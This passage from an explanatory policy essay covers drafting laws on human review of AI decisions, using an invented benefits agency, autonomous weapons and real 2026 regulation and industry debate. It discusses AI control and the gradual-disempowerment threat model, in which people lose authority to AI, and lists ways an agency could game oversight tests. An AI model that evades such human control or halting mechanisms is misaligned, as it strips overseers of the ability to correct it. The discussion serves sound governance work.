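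Irreversible actions also need a check beforehand, because appeals and compensation only work afterwards. A person may notice something the designers never considered, but the check could instead be a second AI system or a 14-day hold. Waiting for a check can itself do permanent harm, for example if a claimant loses a tenancy while a correct payment sits in a caseworker's queue. A human check makes most sense where the action is hard to undo and a delay would do little harm, such as a demand that someone repay five years of benefits.

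Neither of these reasons would apply to an agent known to be perfect. A drafter who relies on them should therefore make the requirement expire after, say, three years unless the regulator finds that people still catch errors that other checks miss.

### A hearing, and someone to answer

A claimant may believe that a person should listen to her before the state refuses her support, even if an AI agent would make no mistakes. This belief assumes that a serious decision should come from someone who can understand what it means to the person affected, and that software cannot. If both assumptions are true, a refusal by software wrongs her even when it is correct.

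*Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal publication In Principle, finds a similar idea behind the EU's AI Act. It traces the Act's oversight requirement to the principle of respect for human autonomy in ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. On this view, software can help the overseer but can't replace human awareness, which takes dignity, rights and social context into account. The article accepts that human oversight may slow many systems or even halt them.

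The best objection is that many claimants may prefer getting the right money quickly to being listened to, and some may rather tell a machine than a stranger about a debt or an illness. A caseworker who spends 72 seconds on a file doesn't listen to the claimant either.

A drafter can meet this objection by giving claimants the right to request a hearing. If the agency refuses 80 of its 400 daily claims and one in ten of those claimants asks for a 45-minute hearing, the hearings take six hours a day, which is less than one caseworker's day. The official must be able to change the decision, and the hearing must come before the refusal takes effect. The agency should also offer hearings by phone and with an interpreter, because the people who most need a hearing may be the least likely to ask.

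Another reason for requiring a person is that someone must answer for the decision. People who have been wronged deserve an explanation from somebody, fear of blame makes people careful, and nobody can punish software. These reasons don't imply that a person should sign each decision, though legislators often conclude that they do. The person who signs may have had no power to prevent the mistake. Britain's rules for senior managers in banks show that a law can make a named person answer for a system without requiring them to approve each transaction.

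This argument supports naming an executive who controls the agency's budget, chooses its supplier and can switch the agent off. It would still be unfair to punish that executive for a failure that no reasonable person could have foreseen. In such cases the organisation can pay compensation, but the claimant may never find anyone to blame.

### Authority over powerful systems

The broadest argument is that people should keep authority over powerful systems whatever the error rate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a detailed version of it, which runs roughly as follows:

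1. Economies, states and cultures have served people's interests largely because they needed people to take part.
2. As AI becomes a more competitive substitute, organisations will come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and others will displace those that resist.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, for example, depends less on its citizens.
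4. Money, politics and culture influence one another, so a loss of control in one makes it harder to keep control in the others.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, without any AI system seizing power.

Each step in this process could look like an improvement because the benefits agency saves money, claimants get quicker decisions, and the error rate falls. Every step would also count as a success under a rule that caps errors.

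One objection is that keeping people in charge also harms people. If an agent would wrongly refuse 1,000 claimants a year and caseworkers would wrongly refuse 3,000, a legislature that requires caseworkers is accepting 2,000 more wrongful refusals a year to preserve everyone's authority. "Human control" may also mean control by a few officials or executives, which is of little benefit to everyone else.

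A caseworker who approves 400 claims a day also has no authority over anything that matters. The people who write the agent's rules, change its supplier or stop using it have that power. The European guidelines of 2019 call this *human-in-command*, which In Principle explains as high-level supervision and the power to decide when and how to use a system. A legislature that accepts the authority argument should protect those powers first. But if the second step is right, it can't do much alone, because pressure from competitors would remain.

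### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued in public about who should hold this authority. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decision-making to superintelligent AI. Mills relied on unnamed sources for this claim, but also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei had favoured letting AI take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

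Others had already taken the opposite side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote in a post, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives human control as a reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

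Amodei rejected Axios's account on the day it appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify giving up self-government. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

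*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

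All these companies sell automation, so their statements are a poor guide to what they will do. But the statements do show that the disagreement is about more than accuracy. None of the executives defended human control by arguing that people make fewer mistakes. Amodei and Altman both rejected handing society over to AI, even though they expect it to become extremely capable.

Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, described a different reason why people might give up authority. He told a Harvard audience in October that many in the industry expect AI to take over running institutions "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If Ball is right, authority could pass to AI without anyone having voted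 for it.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task helps a drafter, although the boundary is less clear than it sounds. Deciding one claim under rules a legislature passed is a task, but choosing to treat ten days of silence from any of 100,000 claimants as a failure to cooperate is closer to governing. The benefits law could therefore let the agent decide claims but require an official to approve and publish every general rule the agent follows.

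### Autonomous weapons

Weapons are the hardest case, because all five reasons for requiring a person apply and so does a strong reason against it. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Nobody can reverse a death, the people killed get no hearing, and it may be unclear who should be held responsible for a mistaken attack. But a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Amodei told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries used them first.

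Governments and campaigners take three main positions on autonomous weapons. The first is that the law should require *meaningful human control*. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), which promotes the laws of war, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control". The second is that of the US Department of Defense, whose directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that the appropriate level varies, and that judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. The third is that only compliance with the laws of war matters. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared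 with the expected military advantage, and to take feasible precautions.

The table applies each position to two invented weapons.

| Position | A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles | Drones that search a city for enemy fighters for two days |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Probably acceptable, because the targets are objects, the area is small and the crew can switch it off | Probably not, because nobody knows whom they will attack, or when |
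| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Acceptable, because the captain decides when to turn it on | Possibly, if the commander knew enough when launching them |
| Compliance with the laws of war | Acceptable if it rarely hits anything else | Acceptable if they tell fighters from civilians well enough |

The first two positions are design standards that require a person, but the American one allows the person to act much earlier. The laws of war are closer to a performance standard. People who rely on them alone can argue that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion, and that a more accurate machine would save lives.

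This argument has two problems. First, the laws of war also assume human involvement. Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so somebody has to form an expectation, and a commander who doesn't know where the drones will strike can hardly do that. Second, results are very hard to measure in a war. The army under suspicion holds the drone's records, and no independent auditor can visit the street the next morning to recheck a sample of the drone's decisions.

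But meaningful human control can also become a formality, since an officer who approves a target every 30 seconds is formally in control of each attack. The American wording is even harder to violate, because a government can defend almost any arrangement as "appropriate".

#### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have not chosen between these positions. On 21 November 2026, a Geneva conference held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the countries gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding.

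Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, but most participating governments replied that the people who wrote that law did not have automated targeting in mind.

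The Swiss hosts called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the glass "half full or half empty". Drafters in other fields therefore can't borrow an agreed definition of meaningful control from arms law until 2028 at the earliest.

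### Writing a human requirement that someone can test

A drafter can avoid arguing over the word "meaningful" by specifying what the person must demonstrably be able to do. The table gives five possible requirements for the benefits agency, assuming that ten caseworkers review the agent's decisions at £25 an hour, including overheads, and that experts cost £40 an hour.

| Requirement | Rough yearly cost | How an agency could game it |
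|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers catch at least a set share of 200 planted errors | £8,000, at an hour of an expert's time for each | Plant obvious errors, warn the staff, or have them challenge nearly everything |
| No caseworker reviews more than 40 claims a day | £440,000 for the ten caseworkers | Count staff who are absent or busy with other work |
| Staff halt the agent within a set time in four surprise drills | Little money, but about 200 claims wait if each drill stops the agent for an hour | Announce the drills, or start the clock late |
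| Overrides take effect, shown by following 100 of them through to payment | £1,000, at 15 minutes each | Discourage overrides, or let the agent refuse again on another ground |
| Each caseworker spends half a day a month deciding claims without the agent | £10,500 | Use easy claims, or record attendance instead of accuracy |

The planted errors, override checks and practice together cost about £20,000, less than a twentieth of what the agency spends on the caseworkers' time, so an agency that can afford human review can also afford to test whether it works.

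#### Planted errors and caseloads

The regulator should choose the planted errors, preferably by copying real mistakes from the random rechecks and changing the names. Two hundred planted errors among 100,000 claims hardly change how often caseworkers see a mistake, so the test doesn't make them unusually alert. The test would usually measure the share of planted errors they catch to within about seven percentage points. The agency must make sure that no real claimant receives a planted refusal.

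A rule that sets a minimum detection rate also needs to limit false alarms, because caseworkers who challenge half of all claims at random will catch about half of the planted errors without reading any files.

The cap of 40 claims gives each caseworker about ten minutes per claim in a seven-hour day. It is the easiest of the five requirements to inspect, using payroll records, but meeting it shows only that caseworkers had the time. The agency could also list a family's four applications as one "claim", so the rule should count decisions.

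#### Halting, overriding and practising

The halting drill should measure the time from when the fault begins, not when somebody notices it, to when the last letter or payment stops. The agent takes 8,000 actions in an eight-hour day, or about 1,000 an hour, so even a halt that takes ten minutes lets nearly 170 more through. The agency should also show that claimants' deadlines stop running while the agent is off.

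The same drill can help define "meaningful human control" for weapons. Suppose a drone attacks 20 seconds after choosing a target, but its operator needs 40 seconds to notice a mistake and call it off. Nobody controls that attack once the drone has chosen its target, so any control has to come from limits that people set before launch, such as the type of target, the area and the length of the mission. The army should repeat the drill with the radio link jammed, because an enemy will try to jam it.

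Override checks have to follow the case long enough to catch a second refusal on another ground. A rule could require the caseworker's decision to stand for at least 30 days unless another person changes it. The regulator should also watch for a fall in the number of overrides, and can use the planted errors to create overrides that need to take effect.

Practice without the agent keeps caseworkers' skills from fading. If experts score the results, the practice also shows how accurate caseworkers are on their own, which the legislature needs to know if it wants to compare the agent with a competent person. Someone should check that the caseworkers aren't using another AI system during the practice.

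#### A performance standard for the oversight

The requirement to keep wrong decisions below 2 percent is a performance standard for the agency's decisions, and the requirement to catch at least 60 percent of planted errors is one for its oversight. The law still requires a person, but it now sets a result for that person's work and lets the agency choose the screens, training and staffing. The halting and override requirements do the same. The caseload cap and the monthly practice are still design standards, which a legislature could drop once an agency had passed the other tests for a few years.

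How a human requirement is tested should depend on why the person is there. If caseworkers are there only to catch mistakes, the legislature should allow a second AI system to be tested on the same task and to replace them if it does better. If they are there to give claimants a hearing, the number of mistakes they catch hardly matters. The regulator could check how long claimants wait for a hearing, whether the official has the power to change the decision, and whether hearings ever lead to a change. These checks don't measure dignity, but they can reveal hearings held only for show.

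Authority has to be tested across the whole agency. Once a year, the regulator could require the agency to switch the agent off for a week. Ten caseworkers who need an hour per claim can decide 70 a day, so 330 of the day's 400 claims would have to wait. That may be tolerable if the agency can pick out the most urgent 40 or 50 and decide those by hand. If it can't, its managers could not use their legal power to stop using the agent without leaving people in urgent need unpaid.

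## Redrafting a human-review clause, with numbers

Suppose the legislature asks for three drafts of the clause on the benefits agent. The first keeps the original rule and adds when the review must happen:

> A person must meaningfully review each decision before it takes effect.

The second drops the person and limits the harm:

> In each year, wrongful refusals must not exceed 2 percent of the agency's decisions on claims.

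The third is a mixture:

> 1. Wrongful refusals must not exceed 2 percent of the agency's decisions on claims in any year. Closing a claim without payment counts as refusing it.
> 2. The regulator must choose and pay an independent auditor, who must decide a random sample of at least 3,000 claims afresh each year.
> 3. A refusal takes effect after 14 days. Within that time, the claimant may ask for a hearing with an official who can change the decision. The refusal is then suspended until the hearing is decided.
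> 4. The agency must be able to stop all automated action on claims within ten minutes after a fault begins, and must show this in four unannounced drills a year. Claimants' deadlines are paused while the system is stopped.

In the mixed clause, the hearing and the power to halt serve purposes other than accuracy, so they would stay even if the agent became very accurate.

A Colorado law resembles the third paragraph. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. DLA Piper (2026) reports that it gives people a right to meaningful human review of adverse outcomes and covers "public benefits, including eligibility and renewal determinations". But the privacy group EPIC notes that only the attorney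 general can enforce the law, so a claimant who never gets a review can't sue. The mixed clause doesn't rely on an enforcer here, because a refusal has no effect until the official has held the hearing.

### What the first two drafts would leave

The figures in this comparison are invented. They are in dollars and use different pay rates from the earlier examples because the closest real rule is American.

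Without review, the agent wrongly refuses 4 percent of 100,000 claims, or 4,000 people a year. Under the review clause, caseworkers spend six minutes on each claim, which takes 10,000 hours and costs $400,000 at $40 an hour. If they catch a quarter of the wrongful refusals, 3,000 remain.

Under the limit clause, at most 2,000 remain if the agency complies. An audit of 3,000 claims at 30 minutes each takes 1,500 hours and costs $120,000 at $80 an hour. The agency must also pay to improve the agent, at an unknown cost.

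The limit works only if the audit is honest. If someone falsifies it and the agency changes nothing, 4,000 wrongful refusals remain, which is worse than under the review clause. Let *q* be the chance of this. The expected number of wrongful refusals under the limit clause is then

2,000 × (1 − *q*) + 4,000 × *q*,

which equals 3,000 when *q* is one half. So on these figures the limit clause is better if the audit is more likely to be honest than not.

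Given what happened in Gujarat, an audit that the agency buys for itself could plausibly have a one-half chance of failing. The two clauses also differ in risk, which the average doesn't show. The review clause leaves 3,000 wrongful refusals whether or not the audit fails. The limit clause leaves 2,000 if the audit works and 4,000 if it fails, and the audit would report 2,000 either way. A legislature that mainly fears the worse case could reasonably demand a *q* much lower than one half.

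### Changing one assumption at a time

The break-even chance of failure is

(*R* − *W*) / (*F* − *W*),

where *R* is the number of wrongful refusals left by review, *W* the number left by a limit that works, and *F* the number left by a limit that fails. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Changed assumption | Review leaves | Limit leaves if it works | Limit leaves if it fails | Break-even chance of failure |
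|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 50 percent |
| Caseworkers catch a tenth of the errors | 3,600 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 80 percent |
| Caseworkers catch half of the errors | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Caseworkers also wrongly turn 800 approvals into refusals | 3,800 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 90 percent |
| The agent alone wrongly refuses 3 percent | 2,250 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 25 percent |
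| The agent alone wrongly refuses 8 percent | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 67 percent |
| The limit is 1 percent | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 67 percent |
| A failed limit still gets the rate down to 3 percent | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 100 percent |

The share of errors that caseworkers catch matters most. If they catch half, the limit clause can at best equal the review clause, and any chance of a false audit makes the limit clause worse. The agency can measure this share with planted errors before the legislature votes, so it has little reason to guess.

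A better agent weakens the case for this particular limit. If the agent wrongly refuses 3 percent without review, review alone brings the rate close to 2 percent, so the limit adds little unless the legislature tightens it.

The comparison is just as sensitive to the cost figures. On the original figures, the limit clause saves $280,000 a year on checking, so the two clauses cost the same if the agency spends that amount on improving the agent. If the improvements cost $500,000 a year, the limit clause costs $220,000 more than review and prevents 1,000 more wrongful refusals, which is $220 for each one. People on food aid in Idaho receive an average of $180 a month, according to News From The States, so preventing one more wrongful refusal costs a little more than one month of one person's aid.

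However, the review clause costs more than it needs to if its only aim is to prevent wrongful refusals, because caseworkers also reread approvals. An agency that refuses 80 of its 400 daily claims makes 20,000 refusals a year. Reviewing only those takes 2,000 hours and costs $80,000, which is less than the audit costs. A drafter who compares an error limit only with review of every decision therefore overstates how much the limit saves.

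The limit clause doesn't forbid reviewers either. If caseworkers catch a quarter of the errors, an agent with a wrongful refusal rate of about 2.7 percent will meet a 2 percent limit.

The mixed clause adds the cost of hearings, which is $60,000 a year if one refused claimant in ten asks for one and each takes 45 minutes. The hearings also provide some protection if the audit is false. If one wrongly refused claimant in ten asks for a hearing and officials correct three-quarters of those cases, 3,700 wrongful refusals remain after a failed audit instead of 4,000, and the break-even chance of failure rises from 50 to 59 percent.

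### An error limit with money attached

The United States already penalises states for errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), its main food aid scheme. States decide who is eligible, but the federal government has always paid for the food benefits. Under a recent law, states with higher payment error rates will have to pay 5 to 15 percent of the benefits, according to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group. The penalties start on 1 October 2027. Congress set the error rate threshold at 6 percent, and USDA (2026), the US Department of Agriculture, put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 percent.

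A payment error is a benefit that is too high or too low. Wrongful refusals don't count, so, as FRAC points out, a state that refused everybody would have a payment error rate of zero. A second measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers refusals, terminations and suspensions. But in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses for good performance, and the new cost-sharing depends only on payment errors.

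FRAC reports that states have responded by demanding more documents and making people renew their claims more often. Arizona's caseload fell by half between January 2025 and February 2026. FRAC attributes such falls to the pressure over error rates, but the same law also expanded work requirements, so we can't tell from the figure how much each contributed. Still, the pressure clearly gives states more reason to refuse claims than to approve them. The 2 percent limit on wrongful refusals would, by itself, favor approving claims, so a finished law would also need a limit on overpayments.

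The American figures also depend heavily on how "error" is defined. FRAC treats the national case and procedural error rate of 43.81 percent for 2024 as the share of eligible people who were wrongly turned away. FNS, the part of USDA that runs the scheme, breaks down the previous year's rate of 44.5 percent in *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The decision was wrong in only 17 percent of cases. Most of the other cases counted as errors had a late or unclear notice, or a fault in the procedure. Those faults can hurt people too, but a legislature that wrote "error" without saying which kind would get a rate more than twice as high as the rate of wrong decisions.

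The invented agency's rate of wrong decisions is close to the real one. Its 4,000 wrongful refusals are 4 percent of all decisions but 20 percent of its 20,000 refusals. A limit of "2 percent of decisions" is looser than it sounds, because it lets the agency get one refusal in ten wrong.

The drafts share a gap in the American measure. If an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the compulsory interview, the state records a proper refusal for "failure to complete interview". The mixed clause should therefore count as wrongful any refusal of an eligible person that the agency caused by leaving calls unanswered, writing to an old address or losing a document.

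Choosing the number is harder than drafting the clause. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* gives the state's goal for its case and procedural error rate as 1 percent, though the national rate was above 40 percent the year before. South Dakota had the lowest payment error rate of any state in 2025, at 2.47 percent. Montgomery and colleagues advise regulators to compare several levels of strictness before setting a standard, and to set one that is attainable. For the benefits agency, that means measuring the agent's error rate before writing 2 percent into a statute.

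### Four changes that a draft should survive

| Change | Review clause | Limit clause | Mixed clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hands work to other agents | Caseworkers still read only the final draft | A wrongful refusal counts, whichever agent caused it | Same, but the halt must reach every agent |
| Claims rise from 100,000 to 1 million | $4 million a year, or 36 seconds a claim | The audit still costs $120,000, but the limit allows 20,000 wrongful refusals | Same, and hearings rise from 2,000 to 20,000 |
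| The provider replaces the model | Caseworkers' experience of its usual mistakes goes out of date | A bad last quarter can hide in a good year | Same, unless a replacement triggers a new audit |
| Errors fall on one group | Each caseworker may read too few of the group's files to notice | The agency can still comply | The agency can still comply, and hearings help only those who ask |

#### Delegation and volume

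A limit at the end of the process works well with delegation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use the score to advise on anaesthetic and to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tuned to the old scores, so it may get worse even though nobody has changed it. A rule requiring separate checks of each system might not catch this.

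The benefits agency could have the same problem if an update to the agent that reads payslips changed what the deciding agent received. Any extra wrongful refusals would still count toward the limit. The limit has to apply to "the agency's decisions", as in the drafts, because a limit on "decisions by the agent" would invite an argument about which agent decided.

The clause on halting covers "all automated action on claims" so that a drill fails if it stops the main agent but leaves a second one sending letters. At ten times the volume, nearly 1,700 actions would go through in the ten minutes allowed for a halt, instead of nearly 170, so the legislature might want to shorten that time.

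More claims make review much more expensive but hardly affect the total cost of the audit, because a random sample of 3,000 measures the rate about as well among a million claims as among 100,000. The audit's cost per claim therefore falls from $1.20 to 12 cents. The mixed clause's weak point is the wait for hearings, which would take 15,000 hours of officials' time a year. Claimants can't be refused before their hearing, but they aren't paid before it either. A drafter could require the agency to pay provisionally if it hasn't held the hearing within 30 days.

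#### A new model

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Under *Recital 128*, this covers a change "which may affect the compliance" of the system, or a change in its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance don't count.

CERRE considers a provider that replaces the model in a recruitment system with a newer one, significantly changing the system's accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial change depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such updates. The provider can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the changes it expects. Exempting anticipated changes is a reasonable way to spare firms from reassessing every minor fix, but it gives the provider some control over when the next assessment happens.

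A simpler trigger would suit the benefits law:

> 5. Within 30 days after any model used in deciding claims is replaced, the auditor must make a fresh decision on each of 1,000 randomly selected claims that the new version has decided.

Each extra audit would cost $40,000. If the provider replaced the model four times a year, these audits would together cost more than the annual one, and the agency might delay useful updates to avoid them. The regulator could reduce the cost by accepting a smaller sample when the old and new versions produce the same results on nearly all of a set of past claims.

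#### Errors in one group

None of the three drafts deals with the last change. Suppose 5,000 claimants need an interpreter. All 2,000 wrongful refusals that the limit allows could fall on them, so that the agency wrongly refused 40 percent of the group and still complied. The annual audit would reveal this only if the auditor looked at the group separately. The mixed clause therefore needs one more paragraph:

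> 6. The auditor must publish the rate of wrongful refusals for each group listed in the schedule, and must take a further sample from any group whose rate appears to exceed 4 percent.

### Equivalence clauses

A legislature that prefers the review clause can still allow exceptions to it. The best-known American model is the workplace-safety *variance*, an order that lets an employer use a different method from the one in the standard. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, quotes the statute on its page *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*. The employer must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that its workplace will be "as safe and healthful as those which would prevail if he complied". Employees must get notice and a chance to take part in a hearing. The order sets the conditions the employer must meet, and the regulator can change or revoke it after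 six months.

The employer must apply before switching to its own methods. In *General Electric Company v. Secretary of Labor* (OpenJurist), the company argued that an employer whose methods were in fact safer should not pay a penalty for skipping the application. The appeals court replied that some employers would wrongly believe their methods were safer. An agency that has just bought an expensive AI agent could make the same mistake.

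A version for the benefits agency might read:

> The regulator may approve another method in place of review if the agency proves that the method will cause no more wrongful refusals than careful review of each decision.

The word "careful" matters because the American test compares the new method with what would happen under the standard. If caseworkers catch hardly any errors, the agency only has to match that poor result. On the invented figures, an agent that wrongly refused 3 percent without review would pass that test.

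Slow approval is a larger problem for AI. OSHA says it typically takes about a year to grant a variance, though it can issue an interim order in the meantime. A provider might replace the agent's model twice in that year. A benefits regulator could approve a testing method instead of a particular version, so each new version would only need to pass the test.

OSHA can also grant a variance for an approved experiment with a new safety technique. A benefits law could allow a similar experiment to settle the most important unknown in the comparison. For six months, the agency would drop human review for a random half of its claims, and auditors would compare wrongful refusals in the two halves. Claimants in the unreviewed half should have a right to a hearing during the experiment.

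The EU's AI Act has a more limited equivalence clause. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission may write *common specifications*, which are detailed technical rules for meeting the Act's requirements. Under Article 41(5), a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution meets the requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". The provider can change the method but must still meet the requirements, including human oversight under Article 14.

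A limit needs no equivalence clause. OSHA refuses applications for variances from performance standards because those standards already leave the method open.

### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects a party that has taken specified steps, even if someone later says it broke the rule. Firms like safe harbours because they know in advance which steps will be enough.

Article 41 of the EU AI Act offers mild protection. A system that follows the common specifications "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements those specifications cover. The Act gives the same benefit to systems that follow harmonised European standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, so the protection is mostly unavailable in practice.

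Texas goes further. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a defendant who substantially complies with a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or with another recognised framework. It also protects one who discovers a violation "through testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing", as quoted by DLA Piper (2025). (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.)

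Those two protections would have very different effects on the benefits law. If following a framework were a defence, an agency could wrongly refuse 4 percent of claims and escape any penalty because it had kept a good risk register. The 2 percent limit would have turned back into a management-based rule. The protection for testing is more useful, because an agency that fears a fine for every fault it finds has a reason not to look. A drafter can narrow it:

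> The agency pays no penalty for a breach that it finds through its own testing, reports within 14 days and corrects. It must still pay every claimant what it owes them.

The last sentence keeps the protection away from the people harmed, who should not lose their money because the agency was honest.

### Review dates

Any number in an AI law may soon be out of date, so the law should say when someone must reconsider it. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets a review schedule for the AI Act. The Commission must consider once a year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses. It must report on supervision by 2 August 2028 and review the whole Act by 2 August 2029, then repeat both every four years. It must also assess enforcement by 2 August 2031. It must propose amendments "if necessary".

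The yearly duty applies even before the high-risk rules do, as the Council of the EU notes. But the 2028 report is due only eight months after those rules start to apply to benefits decisions, and public authorities have until 2030 to make older systems comply. The report will therefore have little evidence about agencies like this one. A review date should come after at least two full years of results.

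A review also depends on the quality of its data. Montgomery and colleagues cite an assessment of 130 American regulations, only one of which had a reasonably complete plan for evaluating it afterwards. The benefits law could specify the data from the start: the audited error rates, the results of hearings and drills, and the share of planted errors that any remaining reviewers catch.

The drafter must also choose whether the rules continue if nobody acts, as under Article 112, or expire, as under a *sunset clause*. American law on temporary variances shows how to write an expiry date that is hard to evade. These variances are for employers who can't yet comply with a new standard. An order lasts a year at most, and the regulator can renew it no more than twice. A temporary permission to run the agent without review could use the same wording. Letting the 2 percent limit itself expire would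 be unwise, because an agency that disliked the limit would only have to wait for it to end.

### When measurement fails

An error limit protects nobody while the error rate is unknown. This could happen if the agency loses its logs, the auditor resigns, or the experts disagree too often to say which refusals were wrong.

If a power plant in America's Acid Rain Program has no monitoring data for some period and its owner can't supply other satisfactory information, the U.S. Code (2011) requires the regulator to treat the plant as "operating in an uncontrolled manner during the entire period". The owner is then liable for fees on the excess emissions. Missing data therefore tends to cost more than bad data, which gives owners a strong reason to keep their monitors running.

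The workplace-safety variance has a different fallback. An employer that breaks the conditions of its variance must comply with the original standard. The mixed clause can combine the two:

> 7. If the auditor cannot decide a sampled claim from the agency's records, the claim counts as a wrongful refusal.
> 8. If the auditor cannot establish the rate of wrongful refusals, or finds that it exceeds the limit, a person must review each refusal before it takes effect, until a new audit shows that the agency complies.

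Reviewing only refusals takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time caseworker, and costs about $6,700. If the agent's error rate has gone back to 4 percent, it would wrongly refuse about 333 people a month, and the caseworker would prevent about 83 of those refusals. This safeguard is weak but much better than none, and the agency can put it in place within days if it keeps someone trained to do the reviews.

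The law should limit the fallback to, say, three months, after which the agent may prepare claims but only a caseworker may refuse one. Without a limit, an agency could lose its records and carry on with nominal review indefinitely. It would have a financial reason to do so, because the fallback costs $80,000 a year, which is less than the audit and far less than a serious attempt to improve the agent.

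### A checklist for judging a draft

Montgomery and colleagues want every performance standard to state what to test, how and how often to test it, who runs the test, and what happens after a failure. The first three questions below apply to any clause that mentions a person, and the rest apply mainly to clauses that require a result.

1. What is the person for, and would the legislature still want one if the system never made a mistake?
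2. Which provision gives that person the time, knowledge and power to do the job?
3. What evidence shows that people in this job catch errors, and how many sound decisions do they spoil?
4. What exactly counts as a failure, as a share of what, over what period and for which groups?
5. How could the regulated party improve the number without helping anyone?
6. Who chooses and pays the auditor, and does a breach cost more than it saves once the chance of detection is included?
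7. Does the draft still work if the system delegates, the volume rises tenfold, the provider replaces the model, or the errors fall on one group?
8. Can the regulated party propose another method, who must prove that it is as good, and will the answer arrive before the technology changes?
9. Who takes over, and within how many days, if nobody can measure the result?
10. When must the legislature look at the rule again, and who is collecting the data it will need?
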